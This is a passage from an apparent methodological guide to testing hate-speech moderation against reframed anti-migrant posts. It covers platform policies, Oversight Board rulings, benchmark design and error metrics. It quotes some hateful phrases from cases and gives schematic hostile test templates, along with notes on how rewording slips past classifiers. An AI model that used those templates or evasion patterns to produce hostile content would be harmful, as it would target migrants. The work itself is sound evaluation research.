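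Meta's current wording dates from 7 January 2025, when the company also renamed the policy from Hate Speech to Hateful Conduct. Under the older text, Tier 1 included calling a group thieves or bank robbers, or claiming that all its members are "criminals". Meta moved these less serious allegations to Tier 2, so users may now assert that most migrants are thieves, as the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) points out. Meta also removed comparisons to filth from Tier 1. The policy now acknowledges that people call for exclusion or use insulting language when they discuss immigration, and it expressly allows room for such speech.

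The revision could mislead anyone who tests the fraud framing with data labeled under the old rules. Annotators applying Meta's rules in 2024 would have marked "most migrants are thieves" as a violation. A system that follows the current rules would allow the post, and a tester using the old labels would count that correct decision as a false negative. The rules on violent crime did not change, so the system would appear weaker on the fraud framing than on the security framing.

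Meta's *Hateful Conduct* rules are stricter for advertisements than for ordinary posts. Advertisers may not insult people over their immigration status, or claim that people threaten the safety, health or survival of others because of their personal characteristics. Some security framings that Meta allows in an ordinary post could therefore break its rules if someone pays to promote the post.

YouTube's *Hate speech policy* lists immigration status and nationality alongside race and religion, and gives migrants no lower level of protection. It bans stereotypes that promote hatred, claims that a group is mentally or physically inferior, and conspiratorial claims that a group is evil, corrupt or malicious. The fraud version of the running example might count as a hateful stereotype. The list doesn't specifically cover claims about what a group costs, so a reviewer would have to decide whether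 the cost version incites hatred. YouTube may also make exceptions for campaign speeches and debates over current government actions.

In its published summary of its rules, X forbids attacks based on race, ethnicity, national origin and religious affiliation, among other traits, but does not list immigration status. X can also restrict a post rather than remove it or leave it up, according to its *California Terms of Service Report* for the second half of 2024. A tester who recorded only removals would miss a restriction on the fraud version.

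TikTok lists immigration status as a protected characteristic. Its guidelines released in April 2024 barred "explicit or implicit" attacks on a protected group (TikTok, 2024), which could cover posts that are not openly hostile. TikTok's *Community Guidelines* (2025) took effect on 13 September 2025. A newer summary from TikTok gives race, religion, gender and sexual orientation only as examples of protected attributes, so immigration status may still count, but a tester should take labels from the full text in force on the day of the test. For advertisements, TikTok's *Discrimination, Harassment, and Bullying* policy protects refugee status and socio-economic background.

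### How the Oversight Board has applied Meta's rules

Written rules leave much to interpretation, and the Board's cases on migrants mostly depend on whom a post is about. Tier 1 does not apply to claims about less than half of a group. Under Meta's internal guidance, moderators should also leave a post up when they cannot tell whether it refers to more than half.

One of the two posts in the Oversight Board's April 2025 decision came from a German Facebook page. It told people to stop coming to Germany because the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". Meta left it up, reasoning that the text could refer to all, most or some immigrants. A majority of the Board read it as a generalisation because it contained no qualifier such as "some", and ordered its removal. A minority thought the post neither stated nor implied that most immigrants were rapists.

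The majority also recommended that Meta reverse its presumption, so that users would have to make clear that they meant less than half of a group. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but may reject its recommendations. It rejected this one in a June 2025 update to its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), arguing that the change would restrict legitimate speech and require users to explain their positions.

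The other post was a meme from the Polish party Confederation that used a derogatory Polish word for a Black man to attack the European Union's migration pact. The majority ordered its removal because they considered the word a slur, and said the post would have been permissible without it. Under that ruling, two posts with the same message about migration deserve different verdicts if only one contains the slur, so a system that distinguished them would be following the policy.

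The Oversight Board's September 2026 ruling *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* concerns a deepfake in which a Scottish councillor appears to welcome refugees "even if they rape our women". Meta thought the accusation applied to only some refugees. A majority of the Board thought it applied to refugees as a whole and overturned Meta's decision to leave the video up. A minority thought the video's target was the politician's supposed views. Since experts read this sentence in three ways, a test should use simpler sentences or report how often its human labellers disagreed.

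The Oversight Board's *Politician's Comments on Demographic Changes* also involved a dispute over the target, although everyone agreed that the post broke no existing rule. The French politician Éric Zemmour had compared population figures and concluded that "Africa colonizes Europe". Meta saw no protected group in the post because Africa is a continent. The Board objected that "Africans" stood for Black and Muslim Africans, but found no direct attack on them. The case also showed that Meta allowed calls for exclusion in discussions of immigration policy, though its public rules did not mention this at the time.

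Courts may apply a different standard. French courts convicted Zemmour of inciting discrimination and religious hatred for a 2016 television appearance where he spoke of "an invasion, a colonization", and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction in 2022. Those remarks named Muslims and demanded that they choose between Islam and France, so the two cases are not equivalent. But both use the colonisation framing, and a tester has to specify whether the labels follow a platform's policy or a country's law.

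Meta's systems can also remove posts that the policy allows. The Oversight Board's *Board to Probe Policies on Migration Commentary in Ukraine Case* (2026) describes a Russian-language post that mocked public outrage at African migrants and argued that Ukraine might need millions of foreign workers. Its author complained that Ukrainians were "scattering all over the world like cockroaches". An automated system removed the post as dehumanising speech, and another automated review rejected the appeal without any human looking at it. Meta's experts later decided that the phrase described the behaviour of some Ukrainians, not their inherent qualities. The removal is consistent with a system that flagged a word on the policy's list regardless of what the sentence claimed.

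### Six mechanisms that apply to any topic

Because platform rules differ and change, a tester also needs a way to describe posts that stays the same across platforms. One option is to label the hostility mechanism, which is what a text does to a group regardless of topic, such as blaming it or casting it as a threat. Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026) drew six such mechanisms from psychology and political science in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*. The last column below applies their definitions to the running example.

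| Mechanism | What the text does | Version of the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary construction | Sets the group apart from "us" | Identity |
| Threat construction | Presents the group as a danger to safety, values, resources or status | Security; cost, as a threat to resources |
| Scapegoating | Blames the group for a social problem | Cost, if the post blames the group for a shortage |
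| Negative evaluation | Expresses contempt without necessarily calling the group dangerous or less human | Fraud |
| Dehumanization | Denies or diminishes the group's humanity | None |
| Action orientation | Urges or justifies harmful treatment | All four |

All four versions demand the group's removal, so they share the mechanism of action orientation. Their other mechanisms vary with the framing. Someone who wants to give all four the same verdict must either base it on that demand or treat contempt, threat and exclusion from "us" as equally serious. Identifying the mechanisms clarifies this choice but does not show which option is right.

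The study covered 2,861,992 posts by 768,438 users on TikTok, X and Truth Social during the 2024 US presidential election. To check the labels, GPT-5 picked out likely examples of each mechanism, and two trained annotators judged 100 posts per mechanism without seeing its choices. Their Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.643 and ranged from 0.427 for scapegoating to 0.823 for dehumanization. People may therefore disagree most about posts that blame a group for a shortage.

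After settling disagreements and adding more examples, the researchers tested five language models on 600 judgments. The best, Qwen3-14B, got 79.7 percent right, and the researchers used it to label the whole collection. It found 93 percent of the cases that humans had confirmed, but only 70 percent of its reports of a mechanism were correct. The published rates imply that it reported a mechanism in 104 of the 338 cases where humans had found none.

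Those 338 cases must have been unusually difficult, because in the full collection the model found scapegoating in only about 0.2 percent of posts and boundary construction in 2 to 3 percent. But a test of reframing would also consist largely of difficult cases, so humans should label it.

The six mechanism labels are descriptive, and a post with one of them may be legitimate. Gerard and colleagues illustrate scapegoating with a complaint that Americans cannot afford healthcare while billions of dollars go to Israel. Many readers would call that criticism of government spending. Their example of action orientation, a demand to detain and deport "criminal illegal aliens", is also a position on immigration enforcement. A platform that removed every post with one of these labels would remove a lot of ordinary political argument.

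Some mechanisms tend to occur together. Posts that drew a boundary had about twenty times the odds of also presenting a threat, with the other mechanisms held constant, and posts that presented a threat had about fifteen times the odds of urging action. But 85 percent of posts with either a boundary or a threat contained only one of the two. A test post with a single line of attack is therefore realistic, at least for this collection, although the most shared Polish posts usually combined several framings.

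The researchers also grouped posts into 2,513 narratives and recorded when each mechanism first appeared. Boundary construction, negative evaluation and action orientation tended to come early, followed by dehumanization and threat construction, with scapegoating last. Boundaries preceded threats in 68.9 percent of the narratives where the order was clear, but threats preceded calls for action in only 40.1 percent, so demands to exclude or punish a group often came before claims that it was dangerous.

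That order fits the running example's assumption that the demand stays fixed while the reason varies. It is weak evidence of deliberate substitution, because different users may have supplied the demand and the reason. The study also covers only one election, and the researchers caution that the order does not show that one mechanism causes another.

### Four questions for labelling a post

The platform rules, the Board's cases and the six mechanisms suggest a procedure for labelling test posts. The tester first writes down the policy that applies and its date, then answers four questions about each post.

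1. Who is the target? The post may name a group or refer to it through a proxy, as "Africans" did in the Zemmour case. The tester notes whether the policy protects that group, and from which attacks.
2. What does the post assert of the whole group? "Most" and "some" can lead to different verdicts, and a claim about one person is not a claim about a group.
3. What treatment does the post urge? It may ask for nothing, for a smaller budget, for exclusion or for violence.
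4. Is the claim about a policy or a people? A useful check is to imagine other people in the same programme. An objection to the programme would still apply to them, while an attack on the group would not.

Some prompting methods give a model a checklist like this, but here people fill it in, and their answers are the standard for judging the model.

For each post *i*, the tester then records three values. *P*ᵢ is 1 if the policy forbids the post, *S*ᵢ is 1 if the system flags it, and *H*ᵢ is 1 if the post is hostile by a standard the tester chose in advance, such as a set of mechanisms. Otherwise each value is 0.

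The system has made an error wherever *P*ᵢ and *S*ᵢ differ. A post with *H*ᵢ = 1 and *P*ᵢ = 0 marks a policy gap.

Versions of a post deserve the same verdict only if *P*ᵢ is the same for all of them. The table applies the procedure to six schematic posts under Meta's current rules. The first four begin with "most" because Meta's guidance on unclear quantities could otherwise determine the result.

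| Schematic post | Answers to questions 2 to 4 | If [GROUP] is a nationality | If [GROUP] is "migrants" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most [GROUP] do not share our customs. They should be removed." | Most of the group; exclusion; people | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| "Most [GROUP] use up public money. They should be removed." | Most of the group; exclusion; people | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| "Most [GROUP] cheat to get what they receive. They should be removed." | Most of the group; exclusion; people | Forbidden | Allowed |
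| "Most [GROUP] are violent criminals. They should be removed." | Most of the group; exclusion; people | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "The council's housing programme for [GROUP] costs too much. It should cut the budget." | No claim about the group; a smaller budget; policy | Allowed | Allowed |
| "A court convicted a member of [GROUP] of benefit fraud this week." (a true report) | One person; no treatment; neither | Allowed | Allowed |

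If the target is migrants in general, a system is correct to allow the cost and fraud versions and flag the one about violent criminals. A critic may still think the policy is too narrow and record a gap for the first three posts. If the target is a nationality, failing to flag the fraud version would be an error.

The right verdict on the identity and cost versions is less certain when the target is a nationality, because the call for exclusion is the only attack in them that the rules clearly cover. Meta may allow such calls in discussions of immigration but does not say what counts as one. A reviewer could reasonably see the post about public money as closer to a policy debate than the post about customs. A system might make the same distinction for a bad reason, and at least one LLM judge has classified hostility to immigrants as comment on policy. When human labellers can't agree whether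 the exception applies, the tester should leave the post out of the main comparison and report it separately.

The budget post also comes close to breaking the policy. If it demanded that the council deny housing only to people of one nationality, it would call for exclusion from social services, which Tier 2 forbids. The verdict on the court report would also change if the author added that the case was typical of [GROUP], because the report would then make a claim about the whole group.

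A series of accurate reports can be part of a campaign, much as the AfD made the housing dispute in Lörrach a symbol of national policy. Reviewing posts one at a time cannot detect such a campaign, and it would be wrong to label a true report a violation because of what other people have posted.

### The dispute over political speech

People who accept all of these labels may still disagree about how much the policy should cover. Those who want wider coverage argue that a narrow rule allows the same attack to be made in other words. In the Zemmour case, a minority of the Oversight Board noted that the post repeated only the more "palatable" parts of the Great Replacement theory, which alleges a plot to replace white Europeans with migrants. They objected that Meta acts against antisemitic conspiracy theories but has no comparable rule for this one, which has helped inspire attacks including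 the murder of 51 Muslims in Christchurch, New Zealand.

Meta replies that it considered rules on conspiracy theories and found that any of them would risk removing a significant amount of political speech. People vote on immigration, and arguments about its cost or its effect on crime are part of the political debate. The majority in the Zemmour case agreed that banning such speech would infringe freedom of expression. In the 2025 cases, a minority of the Oversight Board added that voters should have full access to the views of parties and candidates during an election.

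The majority in 2025 answered that a party can oppose immigration without using slurs or calling immigrants rapists. They also pointed out that hateful posts themselves restrict speech when the people they target withdraw from public discussion. A warning might lead some users to reword a post. When Meta notified users over twelve weeks in 2023 that their posts might break its rules, users deleted the posts more than 20 percent of the time.

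The deeper disagreement is about harm that accumulates. The majority thought that a platform may remove a post because many similar ones together encourage discrimination, even if that post alone would not. They thought waiting until violence is imminent would be too late. The minority said this idea could be stretched so far that it abandoned any real test of causation, and they preferred less intrusive measures than removal. The majority replied that labels or reduced distribution would not stop the harm from accumulating.

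Neither side has much direct evidence. The majority cited expert reports, attacks on migrants and 893 hate crimes recorded by Polish police in 2023. None of this shows that removing posts like these would reduce violence. Meta gave the Board no figures on how much political speech a rule on conspiracy theories would remove, and the Board criticised it for sharing so little about its research.

An automated system removed the Ukrainian post about migrant workers even though it defended migrants, which supports the worry about lost speech. But the post was removed under the ban on comparing people to insects, one of Meta's narrowest and least disputed rules, so even narrow rules can lead to wrongful removals if the system applies them badly. Wider rules on cost or fraud would probably lead to more wrongful removals, because the system would have to distinguish an attack on a group from a complaint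 about a budget. Platforms could estimate the damage before changing a rule by testing the new wording on acceptable posts like the last two in the table and counting how many the system flags.

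## Building a test that changes only the framing

Once a tester knows which verdict the policy requires, the next task is to write posts that differ only in framing. No published test does exactly this, but *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) comes closest. It was built by taking 4,745 hateful comments about 28 groups and using a language model to argue calmly for the same hostile conclusions about the same targets. This removed the insults and changed the argument at the same time, so either change could explain a missed post. The benchmark also sorts the arguments by their logic, such as reasoning from cause to effect, so its results can't be used to compare a cost framing with a fraud framing.

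The way they chose posts probably widened the gap between the original comments and the calm versions. They kept a comment only if more than seven of eleven detectors flagged it, and they used two other classifiers to remove calm versions that still looked hateful. At least four of the eleven detectors were also among the twelve systems they later tested. A tester should choose posts without using any moderation system, because otherwise the selection partly determines the result.

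### How HateCheck isolates one feature

HateCheck is a better model for the design. Paul Röttger and colleagues released this set of 3,728 short English posts in 2021 to find the kinds of post that hate speech detectors get wrong. They based its 29 tests on interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Of these tests, 18 cover forms of hate, such as threats and slurs, and 11 cover acceptable posts that resemble hate, such as "No [GROUP] deserves to die" (Luz de Araujo and Roth, *Checking HateCheck*, 2022).

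Many of the posts come from templates, which are sentences with a slot for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) counts 421 templates that have the same wording and the same correct verdict for all seven groups, of which 325 are hateful and 96 are acceptable. The seven posts from one template form a matched set, meaning they differ only in the feature under test, here the group's name. If a system flags six of them and misses the seventh, the name must have made the difference.

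Another 132 templates exist only for some groups. They include 81 with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, and 30 with harmless words that look like slurs. These are hard cases, so a system could have a higher overall error rate for the groups that have them even if it treated every group alike. Wang and Song therefore compared groups only on the 421 complete templates.

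HateCheck is still in use. *HateXScore* (2026) uses all 3,728 HateCheck posts, among other data, to study how well seven language models explain their verdicts. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) adapts the design to languages of Southeast Asia. But the original posts have been public for five years, and recent models' training data may include them. Writing new posts and keeping them private is safer for a framing test.

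### Fix the target and the demand

HateCheck swaps the group and keeps the rest of the sentence. A framing test keeps the group and the demand, and swaps the reason:

"[GROUP] [REASON]. They should be removed."

The policy has to forbid every version of a post, and it is unclear whether Meta's does, because it allows discussion of immigration. One solution is to write a short policy for the test that forbids any call to expel or exclude a group, whatever the reason. An LLM judge can apply that policy directly. For a trained classifier, the tester has to label the posts by the rules that the annotators of its training data followed, and leave out posts on which those rules are unclear.

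### Write several wordings for each framing

Swapping the reason in a post is harder than swapping the group's name, because a name is a single noun while a reason is a clause with its own length, tone and factual claim. If every fraud post contained the word "cheat", the tester could not tell whether the moderation system was weak on the fraud framing or on that word. Each framing therefore needs many wordings in different sentence patterns.

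It also helps to include two wordings of the same framing in each matched set, because some verdicts will change even between two fraud posts that make the same accusation. If verdicts change just as often between a fraud post and a cost post, the system is sensitive to wording in general, and changing the framing has no additional effect.

Every template should make sense in all four framings. A sentence about forged documents fits the fraud framing but has no natural version in the cost framing, so it belongs in a separate list, like the one HateCheck has for reclaimed slurs.

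### Vary identity cues separately

The group's name should appear in every version of the main test. To study the effect of removing it, the tester can add a second set that repeats each framing with "they" in place of the name and an earlier post in the conversation that identifies the group. If removing the name causes many more misses in the fraud version than in the identity version, the system probably needs the name to recognise the fraud version as an attack on a group.

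Readers must still be able to tell whom the post is about. Su and colleagues asked three annotators to check 500 cases. At least two of them could identify the target in 99.8 percent of posts that named it, 75.6 percent of posts where a vaguer reference replaced the name, and 68 percent of posts where the hostility was also vaguer.

A tester can offset the identity version's extra words for faith or custom by adding the same neutral clause to every version, such as "[GROUP], who follow [RELIGION]". The cost version then contains a religious word, but religion is still not the reason for the demand. If the system catches more cost posts with the clause than without it, the religious word is affecting the verdict.

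### Add matched acceptable posts

A system that flags everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only violations. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their main results have this limitation, since they count only how many hateful posts each system caught. They also built a smaller set of acceptable posts by reversing the conclusion, so that an argument for restricting a group became one for welcoming or protecting it. In a balanced sample of 500 hateful and acceptable posts, the majority of annotators agreed with the intended label for 85.7 percent of the posts.

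If the hostile version accuses a group of something, the acceptable version has to reject that accusation as well as reverse the demand. "[GROUP] cheat to get what they receive. They should stay" reverses the demand but still accuses the whole group of dishonesty, which many policies forbid. The table shows one rebuttal and one neutral statement for each framing.

| Framing | Rebuttal | Neutral statement |
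|---|---|---|
| Identity | "It is false that [GROUP] reject our customs. They should stay." | "The museum has opened an exhibition on the customs of [GROUP]." |
| Cost | "It is false that [GROUP] use up public money. They should stay." | "The council has published what it spends on housing for [GROUP]." |
| Security | "It is false that [GROUP] are a danger to the public. They should stay." | "Police met representatives of [GROUP] to discuss public safety." |
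| Fraud | "It is false that [GROUP] cheat to get what they receive. They should stay." | "A court cleared a member of [GROUP] of benefit fraud." |

The rebuttals share most of their words with the attacks, so they test whether a system can identify what the post claims. The neutral statements test whether the group's name and the topic are enough to trigger a flag.

### Have people check meaning and severity

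Testers often use a language model to write the versions, since a few hundred templates in several framings add up to thousands of posts. They can ask the model to preserve the meaning, but they can't assume that it has. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025), for example, prompted a model to swap the group without changing the level of toxicity, and only a human reader can confirm that the result is equally toxic.

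Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, asked a language model to rewrite scientific claims without changing their meaning. Four researchers compared 282 rewrites with the originals and judged 81.8 percent to be consistent with them. The rate was 90 percent when the model only inserted one decorative word, and 74.5 percent when it rewrote the claim to make it more convincing to reviewers.

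The four researchers often disagreed about which rewrites had changed the meaning, with a kappa of only 0.25. Kappa can be misleadingly low when almost every item gets the same label, because people would then often agree by chance. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided labels, was 0.71. A framing test will probably have lopsided labels too, so the tester should report both measures.

Hostile posts can lose their hostility in the same way. Annotators in the *SoftHateBench* check found a hostile position in 85 percent of the calm posts that named the target, but only 64 percent of the vaguest ones. At that rate, about 72 of every 200 vaguest posts in a framing test would not be recognisable attacks, and a system could be correct to leave them up.

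Annotators checking a framing test should see the versions one at a time and in random order, without knowing the intended framing. For each post, they can identify the target, the demand and the reason, decide whether the policy forbids the post, and rate its severity from 0 to 100, as the WarBias annotators did. A matched set should stay in the main test only if all four versions pass. If each version had an independent 85 percent chance of passing, only 52 percent of the sets would be kept, so the tester would need to write about 380 to keep 200.

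Severity is the hardest feature to match, because toning down the fraud version until the severity ratings are equal could remove the accusation of dishonesty. It is better to keep the natural wording, record the ratings, and repeat the analysis using only the sets whose ratings are close. If the difference between framings disappears in those sets, the system may be responding to severity, which some policies allow for.

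Machine-written style could also cause a false result. Wu and colleagues tested 11 models on whether a table or figure supported a claim. Correcting the claims' grammar had little effect, but rewriting them in a more cautious tone made every model more likely to judge a false claim supported, by 2.4 to 9 percentage points. Inserting a single cautious word raised that probability by 1.4 to 3.7 points. Most models were about as accurate as before, because few of these shifts were large enough to reverse a verdict.

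These models were checking scientific claims, so the figures can't be carried over to moderation, but they do show why a machine should not rewrite only some of the versions. If people wrote the identity posts and a model turned them into cost posts with "perhaps" or "roughly" added, the tester could mistake the effect of the hedging for that of the cost framing. Either people should write all four versions, or the same model should rewrite all four, including the identity version. In a separate check by Su and colleagues, annotators correctly distinguished real posts from generated ones only 57.1 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50, but a classifier may respond to differences in style that people don't notice.

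### Hold whole framings out of training

Developers may want to train a system on some of the test posts. If they divide the posts at random, every framing will appear in both training and testing, and the system may score well only because it has learned these particular sentences.

To measure this problem, Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT, an older language model often used for classification, on parts of HateCheck. In some runs they left out a whole group, such as Muslims. In others they left out one of HateCheck's 29 tests or one of the 11 broader classes of tests. Training improved accuracy on groups and individual tests the model had not seen, but not on unseen classes, and it made the model worse at classifying ordinary tweets.

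They suggest that unseen groups were easier because all the groups share the same templates. A framing test has the same weakness. If every violating post ends with "They should be removed", a model trained on three framings could recognise the fourth by its last sentence. The developer should therefore hold out sentence patterns as well as a framing. With four framings, this takes four rounds. Each round trains the model on three framings and tests it on the fourth, using sentence patterns that were not in the training data.

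Every framing also needs the same proportion of violating and acceptable posts. If all the fraud posts break the policy and most of the cost posts are acceptable, a system can score well by recognising the topic. A similar problem occurred with HateCheck, which includes hateful posts with spaces between the letters but no acceptable posts written that way. Before training on it, a model gave a harmless tweet asking for a scholarship a 98.5 percent probability of being acceptable. After training, the model was almost certain that the tweet was hateful, apparently because its author had spaced out the letters.

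### Calculate the excess error and the flip rate

The policy text has to stay the same across framings. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content*, adding detail to the prompt changed 5 percent of one model's verdicts and 4 percent of another's, which is enough to hide or imitate a small framing effect. Those posts were a random sample, and verdicts on borderline posts may change more often. A tester who runs an LLM judge repeatedly can take the majority verdict or average the runs. Wu and colleagues averaged ten runs for each claim.

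Wang and Song measure the difference between groups with what they call excess error. This is the error rate for one group minus the average error rate for the others, calculated on the same templates:

Δ(*g*) = (1/|*T*|) × Σₜ [ *e*(*t*, *g*) − (1/(|*G*| − 1)) × Σₕ *e*(*t*, *h*) ]

Here *T* is the set of templates and *G* the set of groups. The value *e*(*t*, *g*) is 1 if the system gets template *t* wrong for group *g*, and 0 otherwise. The second sum covers every group *h* other than *g*. Wang and Song used the formula to show that some language models miss hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups.

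To adapt it, the tester replaces the groups with framings. When every template exists in every framing, the formula for framing *f* becomes

Δ(*f*) = error rate for *f* − average error rate for the other framings

The tester calculates it separately for violating posts, where the errors are misses, and for acceptable posts, where they are wrongful flags. Combining the two would let errors in one direction cancel errors in the other.

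A second measure is the flip rate, the share of templates whose versions do not all receive the same verdict. Excess error can be zero even when many verdicts change, if the system misses each framing equally often. The flip rate detects this inconsistency but does not show which framing leads to more errors.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 200 violating templates and 100 acceptable ones, each written in four framings. The numbers below are invented.

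| Framing | Missed violations (of 200) | Miss rate | Excess misses (percentage points) | Acceptable posts flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 10 | 5% | −13.3 | 16 |
| Cost | 30 | 15% | 0.0 | 6 |
| Security | 36 | 18% | +4.0 | 8 |
| Fraud | 44 | 22% | +9.3 | 10 |

The system misses 22 percent of the fraud posts. Its average miss rate for the other three framings is (5 + 15 + 18) / 3, or 12.7 percent, so the fraud framing's excess is 9.3 percentage points.

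Excess error is the error rate for one framing minus the average for the others, so the four values always add up to zero. This suits comparisons between groups, where no group is a natural baseline. When a campaign replaces an identity attack with another framing, however, the identity version is the baseline, and the tester should also report the difference from it. For example, the cost framing has an excess error of zero, even though the system misses it three times as often as the identity framing. Compared with the identity version, the miss rate is 10 percentage points higher for cost, 13 for security and 17 for fraud.

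The flip rate depends on whether the misses fall on the same templates, which the table doesn't show. If the misses overlap as much as possible, the system misses all four versions of 10 templates and at least one version of 44. The verdict then flips in 34 templates, or 17 percent. If the system never misses two versions of the same template, the verdict flips in 120 templates, or 60 percent. In both cases, the system catches the identity version and misses the fraud version in at least 34 templates.

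A different set of 200 templates would have produced somewhat different numbers. Wang and Song estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap. In the example, a program draws 200 templates at random from the original 200, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the excess error and repeats this 2,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.

The program must draw whole templates, with all four versions of each. Drawing the 800 posts separately would treat related sentences as independent evidence and ignore which misses occurred together. The interval for the fraud framing runs from about 6 to 13 points if the misses overlap as much as possible, and from about 2 to 16 if they don't overlap at all. If the tester wrote several templates from the same original post, the program should draw those together too, because they are likely to succeed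 or fail together.

The system misses only 5 percent of the violating identity posts but wrongly flags 16 percent of the acceptable ones, so it seems quick to flag anything about faith or custom. It makes more errors of both kinds on fraud posts than on cost posts, so changing the threshold alone would not fix the problem.

### Why a system that flags everything looks robust

A system that flagged every post would have no excess error in any framing and a flip rate of zero, even though it wrongly flagged every acceptable post. A system that flagged nothing would get the same scores.

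Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, found a real model that behaved much like this. A model passes what they call an "invariance test" if it gives the same verdict to an original text and every altered version, whether or not the verdict is correct. They took a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative and trained it further using only invariance tests and tests of how its confidence should change. It then labelled 95 percent of ordinary reviews negative, although only 47 percent were. But it classified almost all the labelled sentences from the test suite as positive. Predicting one class nearly all the time was an easy way to pass the tests it was trained on.

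The simplest protection is to publish the actual error rates next to the excess errors. The tester can also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations caught and the share of acceptable posts left up. The system in the example catches 85 percent of violations and leaves up 90 percent of acceptable posts, so its balanced accuracy is 87.5 percent. A system that flags everything or flags nothing scores 50 percent.

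### Framing labels that do not carry across countries

A test that works in one country can miss the main arguments in another. In *Generalizability of Media Frames*, Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues (2025) applied the 15 American framing categories from Boydstun and colleagues to 300 Brazilian news articles. Two annotators, one Brazilian and one Portuguese, chose the main framing of each article. They never chose Cultural Identity, and six other categories, including Security and Defense, appeared fewer than 20 times each. The annotators often fell back on general categories such as Economic for unfamiliar issues.

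The two still agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. They had discussed difficult articles after each round, and general categories are easier to agree on, so high agreement does not show that a list covers the arguments people actually use.

The topics may explain part of the result. The articles came from the politics and economics pages of one news site, and the researchers link the absence of the Cultural Identity frame to its use in American debates about migration and guns. A sample of Brazilian articles on migration might have contained it. The annotators thought the list could be reused if the guidelines fitted the local context better.

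Local knowledge also affected individual labels. For an article about student grants, the Portuguese annotator thought *bolsas* meant the stock exchange and chose Economic. The Brazilian annotator knew that access to grants was a major political issue and chose Policy Prescription and Evaluation.

Automatic labelling transferred less well. A classifier trained on American articles chose the right category for 67 percent of other American articles but 53 percent of Brazilian ones. The real drop may be larger, because an answer on a Brazilian article counted as correct if it matched either annotator's label. GPT-4o, which was given the guidelines but not trained on labelled articles, chose correctly for 59 percent of Brazilian articles and 46 percent of American ones.

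A similar problem affects the forms that attacks take. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, omits the tests for reclaimed slurs and for words that resemble slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

Before writing templates, testers should therefore collect local posts and ask people who know the debate to list the reasons given in them. In Poland, the list would have to include the Second World War, which fits none of the four framings in the running example. The same category can also mean different things in different countries. The American guidelines count immigration at the border under Security and Defense, so a post about border queues could receive that label even if it doesn't describe anyone as dangerous. Comparing a system's performance on "security" in two countries makes sense only if the posts in both contain the same accusation.

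## How trained classifiers and commercial services perform when identity terms are missing

Trained classifiers tend to treat a group's name as a sign of hate, so they flag some harmless posts that mention the group and miss some attacks that avoid the usual words. Without a direct test of framing substitution, the closest evidence comes from an audit of five commercial services, research on fear speech, and a 2026 rerun of a hate speech benchmark.

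### How a group's name becomes a sign of hate

People who attack a group usually name it, and researchers often search for such names when they collect posts for labelling. These names therefore appear more often in hateful posts than in acceptable ones. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in Moderation* that 85 percent of the sentences with a neutral word for a marginalised group were labelled hateful in HateXplain, a dataset of short posts. Their published error rates imply that only about 59 percent of their whole HateXplain sample was hateful.

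A hypothetical training set contains 500 hateful and 500 acceptable posts. The group's name appears in 400 of them, of which 340 (85 percent) are hateful. Of the 600 posts without the name, 160 (27 percent) are hateful. A classifier that could learn only from whether the name appears would do best to give a post a score of 0.85 if it does and 0.27 if it does not.

A classifier also takes the other words into account. In a simple model that treats each clue as independent, the rest of the post multiplies the odds of hate by some factor *k*:

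odds with the name = (340 / 60) × *k*

odds without the name = (160 / 440) × *k*

The score is the odds divided by one plus the odds. The table uses invented values of *k* for three kinds of post.

| Rest of the post | *k* | Score with the name | Score without the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement | 1 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Calm complaint about cost | 2 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Open insult | 20 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

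At a threshold of 0.7, this model flags the neutral statement because the statement names the group, and misses the calm complaint when the group isn't named. It flags the insult with or without the name. The name therefore affects the result most in posts with few other signs of hostility.

Modern classifiers process words in context, so they can learn that a group's name is weak evidence of hostility in a sentence about a museum. But they learn this only if the training data include enough acceptable posts that name the group. Otherwise, relying on the name usually gives the right label, and training reinforces that reliance.

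### Five commercial services, tested in 2024

Hartmann and his co-authors sent more than five million queries to OpenAI's Moderation API, Perspective API, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. They could see only the returned scores, not the models or their training data.

The tests used four sets of labelled English posts. Civil Comments (fairly long comments) and HateXplain (short posts) both contain mostly explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied meanings. ToxiGen also contains mostly implicit hate speech, but a language model wrote part of it.

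Each cell below gives the share of hateful posts that a service missed, followed by the share of acceptable posts that it flagged.

| Service | Civil Comments (explicit) | HateXplain (explicit) | SBIC (implicit) | ToxiGen (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% | 25% / 13% | 52% / 7% |
| Google | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% | 22% / 50% | 36% / 39% |
| Microsoft | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% | 42% / 32% | 64% / 16% |
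| OpenAI | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% | 53% / 9% | 33% / 6% |
| Perspective | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% | 55% / 22% | 75% / 1% |

The miss rate that the audit reports for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. The audit also reports that the service was 70.3 percent accurate on ToxiGen, which on a balanced dataset would imply that it missed about 54 percent of hateful posts.

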